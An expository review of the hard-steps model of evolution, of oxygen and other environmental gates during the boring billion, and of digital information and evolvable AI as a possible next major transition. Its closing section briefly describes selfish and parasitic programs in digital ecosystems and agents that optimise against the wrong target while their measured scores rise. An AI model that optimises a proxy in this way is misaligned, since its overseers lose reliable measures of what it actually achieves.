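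McCabe and Lucas tested whether the seven major transitions they had dated fit the timing expected of hard steps. For each transition, they calculated the chance that a hard step in that position would have happened by the estimated date. A value near 50% indicates a good fit. The values were 25%, 10%, 3%, 33%, 23%, 11% and 21%, which is a poor fit, mainly because the first three transitions are bunched near the start. When McCabe and Lucas counted those three as a single step, the values for the resulting five steps were 41%, 70%, 50%, 27% and 33%.

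The bunching is worse with the dates used for the intervals above. If protocells, chromosomes and the genetic code all arose between 4.4 Ga and LUCA at 4.2 Ga, only about one in 630 planets that completed seven hard steps would have such an early cluster. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, concludes that at most one of these early transitions can have been hard. McCabe and Lucas also consider the explanation that life began about 6 billion years ago, before the Earth existed, and travelled here. No independent evidence supports this, and it is simpler to suppose that most of the early transitions were easy.

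A list of four steps using the same dates fits the model well. If LUCA stands for the origin of life and the other steps are LECA, the first animals and language, McCabe and Lucas's measure gives 14%, 67%, 61% and 44%. This only weakly supports the model, because its predictions are so broad that many other lists would fit too.

### Estimating the odds from the dates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each would take on average, whereas the usual approach assumes that the steps were hard and estimates their number. Their main version has four steps: the origin of life at 3.8 Ga, eukaryotic cells at 1.8 Ga, sex at 1.2 Ga and human intelligence at about the present. The window opens at 4.2 Ga and lasts 5.2 billion years.

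Their method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible answers before the data are considered. They assumed they did not know even the order of magnitude of each wait, so they gave every power of ten the same weight. For example, an average wait of 1 to 10 billion years was as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 billion. The shortest wait they allowed was the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, and the longest was 10<sup>10</sup> billion years.

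For each combination of waits, they calculated the probability of the observed dates and divided it by the probability that all four steps would fit into the window. This corrects for the selection effect. Without the correction, very long waits would look practically impossible. The corrected probability levels off as waits get longer instead of falling to zero, because all sufficiently hard steps lead to the same even spacing. The dates can therefore be strong evidence against short waits, but they cannot be used to distinguish a wait of a thousand billion years from one a million times longer.

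The table shows how the dates changed the weight on planets like Earth having at least a given chance of completing all four steps.

| Chance of completing all four steps | Weight before the dates | Weight after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than one in 10<sup>12</sup> | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than one in 10<sup>24</sup> | 71% | 11% |

There are roughly 10<sup>24</sup> stars in the observable universe, so the last row implies that people could easily be alone in it. But this result depends on both the dates and the prior. The dates are evidence against four quick steps at constant rates, while the odds are so extreme because the prior allows extremely long waits. With three steps, limiting each wait to about 40 billion years would put 10% of the weight on odds better than one in ten, and a limit of about 6 billion years would put half the weight on such odds.

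Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such limits unreasonably tight. They point out that if a step needs *N* particular yes-or-no features to come together by chance, its rate falls as 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, so needing 40 features would make it about a trillion times slower. This is a good reason to take very long waits seriously, but nobody has shown that the eukaryotic cell or language depended on such a combination. Natural selection can also build a complicated feature piece by piece.

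Better dates would probably change little. Finding eukaryotes at 3 Ga would still leave room for an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years. In a run with life at 4.2 Ga, sex at 1.7 Ga and a longer window, the weight on a chance above 1% rises only from 0.03% to 0.27%. Other discoveries could overturn the conclusion:

- A second, independent origin of life or of the eukaryotic cell would rule out extremely long waits for that step.
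- Evidence of life within about 5 million years of the first habitable conditions would show that its origin was not extremely rare.
- If the Earth will stay habitable far longer than climate models predict, the case for any of the steps being rare would collapse.

The result would also reverse if people reasoned about their own existence using the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, people should favour possible worlds in proportion to the number of observers in them. Short waits produce many more observers, so they are favoured. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the same reasoning would support almost any strange theory that posits enough observers, but they leave open whether the assumption is right.

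Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years. If their planets stayed habitable 200 times as long as the Earth, the model implies that the chance of completing four hard steps would be up to 200<sup>4</sup>, or 1.6 billion, times as high. Most observers should then live near red dwarfs, but people do not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something, perhaps stellar flares, makes such planets very hostile to complex life. Astronomers can test this, although a hostile environment around red dwarfs could have other explanations.

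### Major transitions are not a list of requirements

Hanson in 1998 and Watson in 2008 took their candidates for hard steps from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list. Mills and colleagues call this a category error. A hard step must be both necessary for human evolution and improbable in the time available. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry chose their transitions for a different reason and never claimed that any of them met either condition. Insect colonies and the Portuguese man o' war, for example, may be major transitions, but people do not descend from them.

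Some proposed hard steps are also missing from the biologists' list. Mills and colleagues compared eight published sets of hard steps that did not simply adopt that list. All eight include the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*, six include eukaryotic cells, five include oxygen-producing photosynthesis and four include complex animals. Photosynthesis is not on the biologists' list. Barrow and Tipler's set of ten steps even includes the internal skeleton.

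This objection is correct. The poor fit of McCabe and Lucas's seven transitions shows that those seven were not all hard steps. It is not evidence against hard steps in general, since nobody had a good reason to expect every major transition to be one.

Carter's argument still holds because it does not depend on the biologists' list, and the mathematics still holds because it applies to any sequence of necessary and improbable events. The evidence for even spacing also seems to hold at first. Mills and colleagues grant that the five most popular candidates are 0.84 billion years apart on average, that the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest, and that this spacing makes the model more plausible.

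The gaps are more regular than the model predicts. If hard steps fall at random, four gaps are all within a factor of three of each other only 10% of the time, and within a factor of two only 3% of the time. This may be partly because Hanson and Watson both proposed even spacing as a test for identifying hard steps. If researchers favour candidates that are well spread out, the spacing is no longer independent evidence for the model.

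In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies to Mills and colleagues. He grants that each known step might have waited for the right conditions or for some slow process to finish, but argues that this leaves a coincidence unexplained. The gaps between the steps are similar in length to one another and to the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Hard steps predict this similarity, but an environmental explanation does not obviously predict it. He adds that we see no sign of other civilisations in the sky, so something on the way to a visible civilisation must be very unlikely.

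The coincidence is real but imprecise, because estimates of the remaining time range from about 0.8 to 1.9 billion years. The lack of evidence for other civilisations also does not show what would make them rare. Hanson notes that a planet might have only one chance at some conditions, such as the right starting composition. Such conditions could make civilisations rare without affecting the spacing of later events. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved hard steps.

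Watson's 2025 paper takes a middle position, in which each hard step starts a slow change in the planet that must finish before the next step can happen. These delays use up part of the window, so the number of hard steps is roughly the time before people appeared, minus the delays, divided by the time left in the window. If people appeared after 80% of a 5.7-billion-year window and the delays totalled 1.5 billion years, the estimate falls from four steps to between two and three. Watson suggests the steps were photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell and then human beings.

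The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argued in 2009 that the fossil record shows no tendency for other lineages to evolve human-like intelligence, the final step in the sequence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite this as support for the view that such intelligence is rare. But his argument is also a reason for caution about the whole sequence, which treats one species' ancestry as a series of stages that intelligent life elsewhere would have to repeat. If intelligence could arise by quite different routes, we could infer little about how common it is from the odds against the human route. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if much easier routes existed, observers should expect to have arisen by one of them.

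### Why early life does not prove that life starts easily

In 2002 Lineweaver and the astronomer Tamara Davis argued that life's rapid appearance on Earth suggests that life is fairly common in the universe. An event that happens almost as soon as it can is usually an easy one. But on a planet with observers, life had to begin early enough to leave time for everything that came afterwards. If several later steps were hard, planets where life began late would rarely have produced observers.

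Life may have begun within 200 million years of the first oceans. If its origin was one of four hard steps, the chance of so early a date is 14%, however improbable that origin was. If life usually starts within about 100 million years, the chance is about 86%. The early date would therefore favour an easy origin by a factor of about six, but someone who began with odds of a hundred to one in favour of a hard origin should still think a hard origin more likely.

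The evidence would be weaker if life began later than the preferred date for LUCA suggests. A first step at 3.4 Ga, the latest plausible date for LUCA, would come 1 billion years after the oceans formed, close to the average for four hard steps. Carter's Mars hypothesis would also weaken it, because it lengthens the time in which life could have begun. But if Moody and colleagues' date for LUCA is right, life must be older still, since LUCA was already a complex cell.

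### When catastrophes undo a step

The even spacing also depends on each step being permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended Carter's model to include catastrophes that can undo a transition. If these happen at a rate μ, life that waits a time *s* for its next step has only an e<sup>−μ*s*</sup> chance of keeping its earlier gains. Successful planets are then mostly those where the next step came quickly. When many catastrophes would be expected within the window, the wait for a hard step on those planets averages about 1/μ, however hard the step was.

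This can produce an apparent acceleration. Suppose that each new form of life is more fragile than the last, and that catastrophes send life back to its first stage every 400 million years on average during one stage, every 200 million during the next, and every 100 million during the one after that. On the planets that succeed, the waits at these three stages would average a little under 400, 200 and 100 million years. The intervals would roughly halve each time, although the steps had become no easier. This is hard to test on Earth, because lineages that a catastrophe wiped out billions of years ago may have left no recognisable fossils.

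### Why the spacing cannot be extended into the future

On a successful planet, the dates of hard steps look just like those of events that happen at a constant rate, so the Laplace test cannot distinguish them. A short run of shrinking intervals would not count against hard steps either, because randomly timed events sometimes produce one.

The even spacing of past hard steps doesn't imply that the next one will come in about 1.1 billion years, because the selection effect applies only to the past. The steps that led to people had to happen before anyone could date them, but the next one may never happen. If it takes 100 billion years on average, its chance of happening in the remaining billion years is about 1%. Extrapolating from shrinking intervals fails for the same reason, even if catastrophes made the past intervals shrink.

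A transition that comes within the next few centuries would almost certainly not be a hard step. Hanson makes this point about space colonisation, which he thinks would take humanity far less than a million years if it happens at all. The dates of past hard steps give no information about when such a transition would happen, because an easy step takes about its usual time whatever else happens in the window.

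## Waiting for the environment: the boring billion

The hard-steps model attributes the long waits in the history of life to luck. The waits may instead be due to environmental gates, which are conditions the planet had to meet before the next transition could happen, such as enough oxygen in the air. If gates set the timing, the intervals between transitions mostly reflect the pace of changes in geology and ocean chemistry, and give little information about how improbable each transition was.

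The main test case is the boring billion, the period from about 1.8 to 0.8 billion years ago. The first plastids, the oldest known multicellular eukaryotes and the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) all date from its first 200 million years. Animals probably appeared only after it ended, and the fossil record shows little change in between.

### What stood still and what did not

The most thorough count of fossils from this period is *Quantifying the global biodiversity of Proterozoic eukaryotes* by Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2024). They compiled 2,731 species of fossil eukaryotes from 263 rock sections, dating from about 2,090 to 509 Ma. Because some sections lack good dates of their own, they used a computer program to find the order of first and last appearances that fits all the sections with the least adjustment, then dated the combined sequence with 185 radiometric ages.

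The number of species stayed low throughout the boring billion and rose only slowly. Fewer than 15 new species appeared per half-million years, and for much of the middle of the period almost none did. This changed at the global glaciations of 720 to 635 Ma, when ice twice came close to the equator. Afterwards the number of species rose quickly, and species appeared and disappeared much faster. From 581 Ma, for example, about 64% of species disappeared within 8 million years, and another peak followed at 557 Ma.

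Poor preservation could also produce a flat curve. Tang and colleagues repeated the count with equal sample sizes and without doubtful fossils, and the curve kept its shape. The amount of surviving rock barely correlated with the number of species. Tang and colleagues still accept that poor preservation or sampling may contribute to the flattest stretches.

The low turnover is less certain than the low number of species. In the combined sequence, levels with a first or last appearance are on average 6.6 million years apart before 635 Ma, compared with 0.2 million years between 635 and 539 Ma, so short bursts of change are easier to miss in the older rocks. Palaeontologists also have to define these species by shape, and organisms with quite different ways of life could have the same simple round shape.

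Ocean chemistry also seems to have been fairly steady. The ratio of heavy to light carbon in limestone hardly varied, large phosphate deposits are rare, and there were no widespread glaciations. But the continents kept moving. They formed the supercontinent Nuna, which broke up, and later a second supercontinent, Rodinia.

Evolution also continued. UC Santa Barbara's *Even the oldest eukaryote fossils show dazzling diversity and complexity* describes 26 kinds of microfossil from Australian rocks 1.64 billion years old. One had a trapdoor in its protective wall, which the cell must have opened with an enzyme that dissolved the wall in the right place. Multicellular red and green algae had appeared by about 1 Ga. Tang and colleagues reconcile these innovations with the flat curve by proposing that the main eukaryotic groups became dominant long after they originated. A list of major transitions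 dates origins, so a period with a flat species count can still contain several transitions.

### The oxygen gate

Geologists invoke oxygen more often than any other environmental constraint. The early atmosphere had almost none. During the Great Oxidation Event, between 2.4 and 2.2 Ga, oxygen rose permanently above 0.001% of its present level. It then probably stayed between 1% and 10% of that level for well over a billion years, although some estimates are as low as 0.05%. It settled near its present level only between 420 and 400 Ma.

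Mills and colleagues compare this history with how much oxygen different organisms need. Early eukaryotes probably used oxygen to release energy and to make steroids for their membranes. The estimate of what animals need comes mainly from the physiology of living species, and the one for people from the highest permanent settlements. The delays in the table are based on working dates of 2.2 Ga for the merger with the mitochondrial ancestor, 1.75 Ga for LECA and 750 Ma for animals.

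| Transition | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air held that much | Delay before the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | 0.001% to 0.4% | By about 2.2 Ga | Almost none to the merger; 450 million years to LECA |
| Animals | 0.1% to 1% | Disputed: by 1.4 Ga, or only shortly before animals arose | 650 million years, or very little |
| *Homo sapiens* | 53% to 59% | Reliably from about 400 Ma | About 400 million years |

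The wait for oxygen could account for most of the longest interval on every list, the 2,450 million years between LUCA and LECA. About 2,000 million of those years passed before oxygen became a lasting part of the air. If the eukaryotic cell needed oxygen, only the remaining 450 million years are evidence of how hard it was to evolve.

Fossils from northern Australia give the most direct evidence that early eukaryotes depended on oxygen. Lechte, Riedman and colleagues (2026), in *Early fossil eukaryotes were benthic aerobes*, studied microfossils between 1.75 and 1.4 billion years old from eight drill cores through the sediments of an ancient shallow sea. The type of sediment showed whether each sample had formed in a lagoon, near the coast or further offshore, and its chemistry showed whether the bottom water had contained oxygen. Pyrite, for example, forms where there is no oxygen to react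 with the sulphur.

The eukaryote fossils came almost entirely from places where the bottom water had contained oxygen, mostly near the shore. Oxygen-free samples had plenty of other fossils but no eukaryotes, so poor preservation probably doesn't explain their absence. Lechte and colleagues infer that these eukaryotes lived on the seafloor, because if they had floated near the surface, their remains would have sunk into oxygen-free mud as well. Their size, complexity and need for oxygen suggest that they already had mitochondria.

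Oxygenated seafloor was patchy at the time because the air held 1% or less of today's oxygen. In UC Santa Barbara's *Early complex life clung to oxygenated seafloors*, the researchers suggest that this limited habitat could explain why eukaryotes stayed scarce for nearly a billion years. They note that fossils from 800 Ma are mostly the same kinds as those from 1.7 Ga. Leigh Anne Riedman, one of the study's lead authors, goes further in McGill University's *Study finds early complex life lived in oxygenated seas* (2026), saying that oxygen "was dictating eukaryote evolution from its early stages".

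The fossils show where eukaryotes lived in one region, but not what stopped them from spreading. Javaux warned in 2025 that the early fossil record is too unevenly sampled to establish any pattern of habitats. Susannah Porter, the study's senior author, is puzzled that eukaryotes did not live in the surface water, where oxygen was plentiful. They should have moved there if a shortage of oxygen had been their only problem.

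### Evidence against simple oxygen control

Many eukaryotes need no oxygen. Biologists once thought these were primitive survivors from before the arrival of mitochondria. According to *Animals, anoxic environments, and reasons to go deep*, closer study showed that they all have organelles descended from mitochondria, some of which release energy by a fermentation that produces hydrogen. *Early evolution without a tree of life* (2011) argues that they inherited the ability to live without oxygen from a common ancestor that could live with or without it, and that the main eukaryotic lineages diversified while the seas largely lacked oxygen. The Australian fossils count against diversification in oxygen-poor seas, but they are compatible with such an ancestor.

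Animals are harder to explain with the oxygen gate, because there may have been enough oxygen for them long before they appeared. *Protracted ocean oxygenation in the early Mesoproterozoic* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually heavy molybdenum in Chinese shales from 1.33 Ga. Sediments under oxygenated water take up the lighter isotopes of molybdenum more readily, which leaves the sea with more of the heavier ones. Mud under water rich in hydrogen sulphide takes up nearly all the molybdenum, so it can record the isotope mix of the whole ocean. Together with older evidence, the heavy molybdenum in the shales suggests that the sea was relatively well oxygenated throughout 1.4 to 1.3 Ga, when the air may have held more than 4% of its present oxygen.

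That is at least four times what the simplest animals need, more than 500 million years before the working date for their origin. Jia and colleagues suggest that the extra oxygen helped early eukaryotes to diversify, but Tang and colleagues' species curve is nearly flat from 1.4 to 1.1 Ga. Perhaps these oxygen estimates are too high, since others for the boring billion are below 1%. If they are right, something other than a lack of oxygen delayed animals and other new eukaryotes.

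*Controls on the evolution of Ediacaran metazoan ecosystems* reports that some of the earliest large organisms, several soft-bodied communities from the period just before the Cambrian, lived on seafloors where the water mostly lacked oxygen. They may have settled there during oxygenated spells too short for chemical methods to detect. Several probable animals, such as *Kimberella*, occur only where the bottom water had oxygen, so these finds are stronger evidence against the idea that low oxygen held back large organisms in general than against the idea that it held back animals.

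A little oxygen may even have been worse than none for the evolution of larger multicellular bodies. Mills and colleagues describe an experiment in which snowflake yeast evolved larger clusters without oxygen and at 72% of the present level, but stayed close to its original size at 27%. Oxygen diffuses only a short way into a cluster, so when it is scarce, it doesn't reach the inner cells of a large one. The result may not apply to the single-celled ancestors of animals, which probably had beating flagella that could have drawn in fresh water.

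Oxygen also fails to explain when people appeared. It set the earliest possible date, but people came about 400 million years after the air could support them, so something else must have determined the timing. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years.

### Nutrients, temperature and shallow seas

A shortage of phosphorus may also have delayed evolution. All cells need phosphorus, and the sea gets its supply from weathered rock. More phosphorus allows more photosynthetic organisms to grow, and when sediment buries their remains, some of the oxygen they released stays in the air and water. A shortage would therefore keep both food and oxygen scarce. Large phosphate deposits from the boring billion are rare, which is consistent with a shortage, but the Chinese shales from 1.33 Ga are rich in phosphorus,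 so any shortage cannot have been equally severe everywhere.

Temperature may have delayed an earlier transition, the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis. Living cyanobacteria cannot grow above about 73°C, and some chemical evidence puts the temperature of the Archean sea above 70°C. On that evidence, cyanobacteria could not have evolved until the sea cooled. Many climate modellers instead estimate 0 to 40°C, which would have been cool enough for them.

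Later, global glaciations could have allowed animals to evolve. Watson discusses a proposal that the ice confined life to small, isolated refuges, where groups of cooperating cells could have established themselves without outsiders invading and exploiting them. The ice would also have killed many established species and left room for new ones. If animals had already arisen by about 750 Ma, the ice came too late to explain their origin, but it could still explain why they became large and diverse only afterwards. The fossil curve cannot show whether the ice was responsible, because oxygen, phosphorus and the carbon cycle also began to fluctuate strongly after the boring billion.

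Müller, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Proterozoic expansion of passive margins and reduction in volcanic outgassing*, trace several of these conditions to the movement of continents. They combined a reconstruction of plate movements over the past 1.8 billion years with a model of how carbon moves between the Earth's interior, the oceans and the air. The proposed sequence runs as follows:

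1. Nuna began to break up about 1.46 billion years ago. Over some 350 million years, the total length of the quiet continental edges where broad shallow seas form doubled, to about 130,000 kilometres.
2. The zones where one plate sinks beneath another became shorter. The net release of carbon dioxide from the Earth's interior fell by more than half, while more carbon ended up as limestone in the ocean crust.
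3. The climate cooled. Rocks then used up less oxygen as they weathered, so more of it stayed in the air.
4. Eukaryotes diversified in wide, mild, oxygenated coastal seas.

The model directly supports the first two steps, and the researchers infer the others. University of Sydney's *Earth's 'boring billion' created the conditions for complex life* (2025) links the wider shelves to the first fossil eukaryotes, which it dates to about 1.05 Ga. But the Australian fossils are up to 700 million years older, so eukaryotic cells cannot have needed the wider shelves to evolve. The number of fossil species also stayed almost constant while the shelves were growing. The model may better explain multicellular algae, since the red alga *Bangiomorpha* appeared shortly after the shelves reached their greatest extent.

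### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues use gates in a rival to Carter's model. They propose that none of the five most popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, was improbable, and that each happened fairly soon, in geological terms, after the Earth first met its requirements. In their model, humans appeared late because the conditions they need have existed for only the last 9% of the planet's history.

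On this view, a change in the environment permits a transition but does not cause it. Several lineages that are ready should therefore make the transition at about the same time, once the environment allows it. Complex multicellularity fits this expectation quite well, since red algae, animals and land plants all became complex within about 350 million years of one another. The eukaryotic cell does not, because only one origin is known. In that case, the view holds only if other origins left no trace or the first eukaryotes kept later origins from succeeding.

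This explanation also requires that the environmental changes were likely. Once photosynthesis was producing oxygen, the Great Oxidation Event followed within about 100,000 years on one account and after hundreds of millions of years on another. Mills and colleagues argue that on either account it was bound to happen eventually. They concede that if the rise of oxygen was improbable, it would be a hard step too, though a geological one. They also do not claim that the evolution of *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

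They propose three kinds of test. One is to find out whether the supposedly one-off origins happened only once and, if so, whether improbability or competition was the reason. Another is to measure what each step required, including temperature, salinity and food supply as well as oxygen, and compare the results with reconstructions of when the Earth first met those requirements. With so many possible requirements, researchers could probably find one that was first met at a convenient time for almost any transition, so they should settle the requirements before looking at the dates.

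The third test, which uses planets around other stars, is the most promising because it does not depend on a single history. If there are no hard steps, atmospheres like those of the Archean, the Proterozoic and the present should all be common on Earth-like planets, with the later types on older planets. Watson, who thinks that oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, predicts that astronomers will almost certainly find no oxygen-rich biospheres. Oxygen alone would not show that a planet has life, because reactions without life can also produce it. Oxygen and methane together would be much stronger evidence, since the two gases react with each other and something must keep replacing them.

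### Hanson's four kinds of step

Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* by distinguishing four kinds of step. The last column of the table gives the spacing that each definition implies.

| Kind of step | What has to happen | Spacing to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | An outside condition changes | Follows the dates of the environmental changes, with no pattern of its own |
| Delay | A process of roughly fixed length finishes | As long as the process takes, whatever the deadline |
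| Repeated trial | Life keeps searching for a rare solution | If hard, even on average, with a similar time left at the end; if easy, close to its usual waiting time |
| Single trial | A planet or its life settles permanently into one state, which may be the wrong one | No wait; changes how many planets succeed, but not the dates |

Mills and colleagues rely on enabling steps and delays that could be of any length, so Hanson objects that it would be a coincidence for the gaps to be similar to each other and to the time left. The rise of oxygen and the brightening of the Sun are separate processes, and nothing in the model makes them take similar amounts of time.

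The similarity among the gaps is the weaker part of this objection, because hard steps would usually leave irregular gaps on a single planet too. The time left at the end of the habitable window is a better argument, but a single hard step would explain it. Suppose the window lasts 5.4 billion years and gates and delays use up 3.4 billion of it. One hard step in the remaining 2 billion years would come halfway through on average, leaving 1 billion years at the end. Hanson notes that Carter's model still applies in this way to whatever part of the window is left. His reply is therefore a good objection to a history with no hard steps, but not to one in which gates account for most of the time.

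A selection effect could also explain why oxygen rose late. Suppose that planets differ widely in how long oxygen takes to build up in their air, and that most stop being habitable before it does. Observers would then usually live on planets where oxygen rose in the later part of the habitable period, just as Carter argued for improbable biological steps. This would explain the coincidence without requiring any improbable biological steps, but it would contradict the claim by Mills and colleagues that the rise of oxygen was probable.

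### When life makes the gate

Cyanobacteria produced the oxygen, so an environmental gate can depend on an earlier evolutionary step. Watson estimates that about half a billion years passed between the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation Event, and a billion or more between the first eukaryotes and the environmental upheavals that preceded large animals. In his account of the second delay, eukaryotes slowly gave rise to algae and fungi, which colonised the land in lichen-like partnerships. These partnerships broke down rock, which removed carbon dioxide from the air and helped cause the global glaciations. Other geologists attribute the cooling to the break-up of Rodinia, in which case this gate depended little on life.

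Through feedback of this kind, a transition can delay the next one as well as prepare the planet for it. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which the earlier photosynthesis begins to produce oxygen, the longer the air takes to fill with it. Pockets of oxygen in the sea cause phosphorus to be buried with organic matter, and the resulting rock cannot release it until the air contains oxygen. An early start therefore locks away phosphorus that later photosynthesis would have needed. If oxygen production starts late, phosphorus builds up in the sea first, so the air fills with oxygen quickly. In some versions of the model with a very early start, the Great Oxidation Event never happens.

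Feedback may also have kept oxygen low for long afterwards. When oxygen rose, old organic matter in exposed rocks reacted with it faster, which pulled the level back down. Donoghue and colleagues describe a general pattern of long stable states separated by shorter periods of change. The boring billion would be one of those stable states.

### Do gates produce acceleration?

Gates could cause a steady acceleration only if each one opened after a shorter wait than the last. The second of Watson's two delays was longer than the first, at a billion years or more compared with about half a billion. The rises in oxygen seem to fit an acceleration better, because the second gap between them is much shorter than the first. The first rise ended by 2.2 Ga, the second began after 0.8 Ga, and the third ended at about 0.4 Ga. But the series ended with the third rise, and oxygen has stayed near its present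 level since.

A single gate could also explain why the transitions seem to accelerate when the count starts at LUCA. If eukaryotes and everything descended from them had to wait for oxygen, the transitions after LUCA would bunch together in the second half of the period even if they happened at a constant rate once the gate opened. The Laplace test can check this. For the 1995 list, *U* is +1.65 when the window starts with LUCA at 4.2 Ga, right at the threshold for acceleration. If the window starts at the end of the Great Oxidation Event, at 2.2 Ga, the average date of the same four events is exactly at its midpoint, and *U* falls to 0. For the 2015 list, *U* drops from +1.71 to +0.12. Starting the window at 2.4 Ga instead gives the 1995 list a value of only +0.29.

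Four events are too few to show that the rate was constant after oxygen rose, and the test would not detect a moderate speed-up. But a single rise in oxygen accounts for the apparent acceleration without any law of shrinking intervals. That rise would speed up the transitions only once, so it gives no reason to expect later intervals to keep getting shorter.

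## Digital information and AI as a candidate next transition

Both of the biologists' lists end with language, but at the end of *The Origins of Life* (1999), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry treated electronic storage and communication as a further change in how people pass on information. They asked whether electronic devices might one day copy themselves and replace the organisms that made them, or enter a symbiosis with genetic life, and said they did not know.

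Digital information and AI have a fairly good claim to be a major transition under the information criterion, but so far almost none under the individuality criterion.

### From writing to trained models

Writing let people store words outside their memories and learn from others they had never met. Scribes copied texts by hand and added new errors each time. A printer could make hundreds of copies from one set of type, so readers far apart had the same text. Digital storage represents words, images, sounds and programs with the same two symbols, and computers can check each copy against the original, so a file can pass through a million copies without changing.

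Writing and print look more like improvements to an existing inheritance system than new ones. Language already had unlimited heredity in Szathmáry's sense, since people could say anything they later learned to write down. Writing and print made copying more accurate, but so did better DNA repair, which nobody lists as a major transition.

Trained AI models are a stronger candidate. A model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs its tasks well. Large models have many billions of them. Nobody writes the model's skills down, and researchers can only partly work out how the weights produce them, but copying the weights copies everything the model has learned. People, even with language, have to teach a skill to pass it on, so the child of two mathematicians still has to learn arithmetic from the beginning.

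*Information in the Biosphere* (2016), by Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp, estimated that the world stored about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes of digital data in 2014, roughly 500 times as much as the genomes of all living people contain if each person's genome counts once. The DNA in all the cells on Earth would come to about 1.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> bytes. Digital storage would match that total in about 110 years if it kept growing by 38% a year, or in about 135 years at 30%.

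These figures show how fast storage has grown, but they show little about heredity. The DNA total counts the same genome again in every cell of a body, and the digital total also includes many duplicates. Evolution also doesn't require a large quantity of information, since HIV evolves quickly with a genome that would fit into about 2.4 kilobytes. Gillings and his colleagues make a better argument from the properties of digital information, which computers copy accurately, people can recombine almost without limit, and AI can act on.

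*Pan-Evo* compares the division between information carried by people and information carried by AI to the early stages of a new species forming. The comparison holds only if AI has its own line of descent and differences between versions affect which ones leave copies.

### The conditions for evolvable AI

Szathmáry returned to the subject in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 with Viktor Müller, a biologist who studies the evolution of viruses, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that current trends may soon produce evolvable AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Like organisms, such systems must multiply and have heritable differences that affect how many copies they leave. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains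 that leaving copies can mean that people reuse, adapt or deploy one version more than another.

Müller and his co-authors distinguish two settings. In the first, the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. Programmers have worked this way for decades. Promptbreeder, for example, varies the instructions given to a language model and keeps those that work best. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

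In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal, and whatever is good at persisting and spreading becomes common. The classic example is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites were shorter and so quicker to copy. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

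Müller and his co-authors conclude that selfish behaviour is the default in such ecosystems. A newer experiment, *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), suggests that this depends on how programs obtain resources. Its self-replicating programs had to earn energy by solving tasks together, and they repeatedly settled on strategies that did not destroy other programs. "Default" is therefore too strong a word, but the result doesn't refute the warning, because nobody can guarantee that an open environment will reward cooperation.

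Whether programs copy themselves may also affect what can evolve. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) compared 32-byte programs that had to evolve their own means of copying with programs that the system copied automatically. When copying had to evolve, programs came to solve the same task from a wider range of ancestors. This difference remained when the researchers raised the mutation rate in the automatic version.

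### Acquired traits and ready-made modules

AI could evolve much faster than organisms because its variation need not be random. If a developer trains a model further on legal documents, every later copy has the new skill, whereas a weightlifter's children are not born with stronger muscles. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist who thought it occurred in organisms.

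Developers can also exchange parts of models, either by sharing adapters, which are small files that change how a model behaves, or by merging the weights of two models. Müller and his co-authors compare such exchanges with the way bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model might predict which function it needs in order to spread and then find code that provides it, instead of waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance.

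Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to compare these kinds of evolution. Each individual chooses one of two actions. The first succeeds with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage whose members choose the first action with probability *f* grows fastest in the long run if *f* equals *p*. Otherwise its expected logarithmic growth per generation falls short of the best possible by

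*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If *p* is 0.8 and most of the population has an *f* of 0.5, the shortfall is about 0.19, so these lineages typically grow by only about 82% as much per generation as the best lineage. If one individual in a million has the best behaviour, its descendants will become as common as everyone else after about 72 generations of natural selection. If only one in a billion has it, this takes about 108 generations.

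Lamarckian evolution avoids this wait because all lineages can learn and pass on what they learn. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, each agent also creates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. They prove that agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three if learning is effective enough. Extra variants help most with easy problems, and their benefit approaches a limit on hard ones.

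This speed is harmful if the agents test their variants against the wrong target, because testing more variants leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection may eventually correct the error, because it acts on real outcomes, but perhaps slowly.

### Why general intelligence may not be necessary

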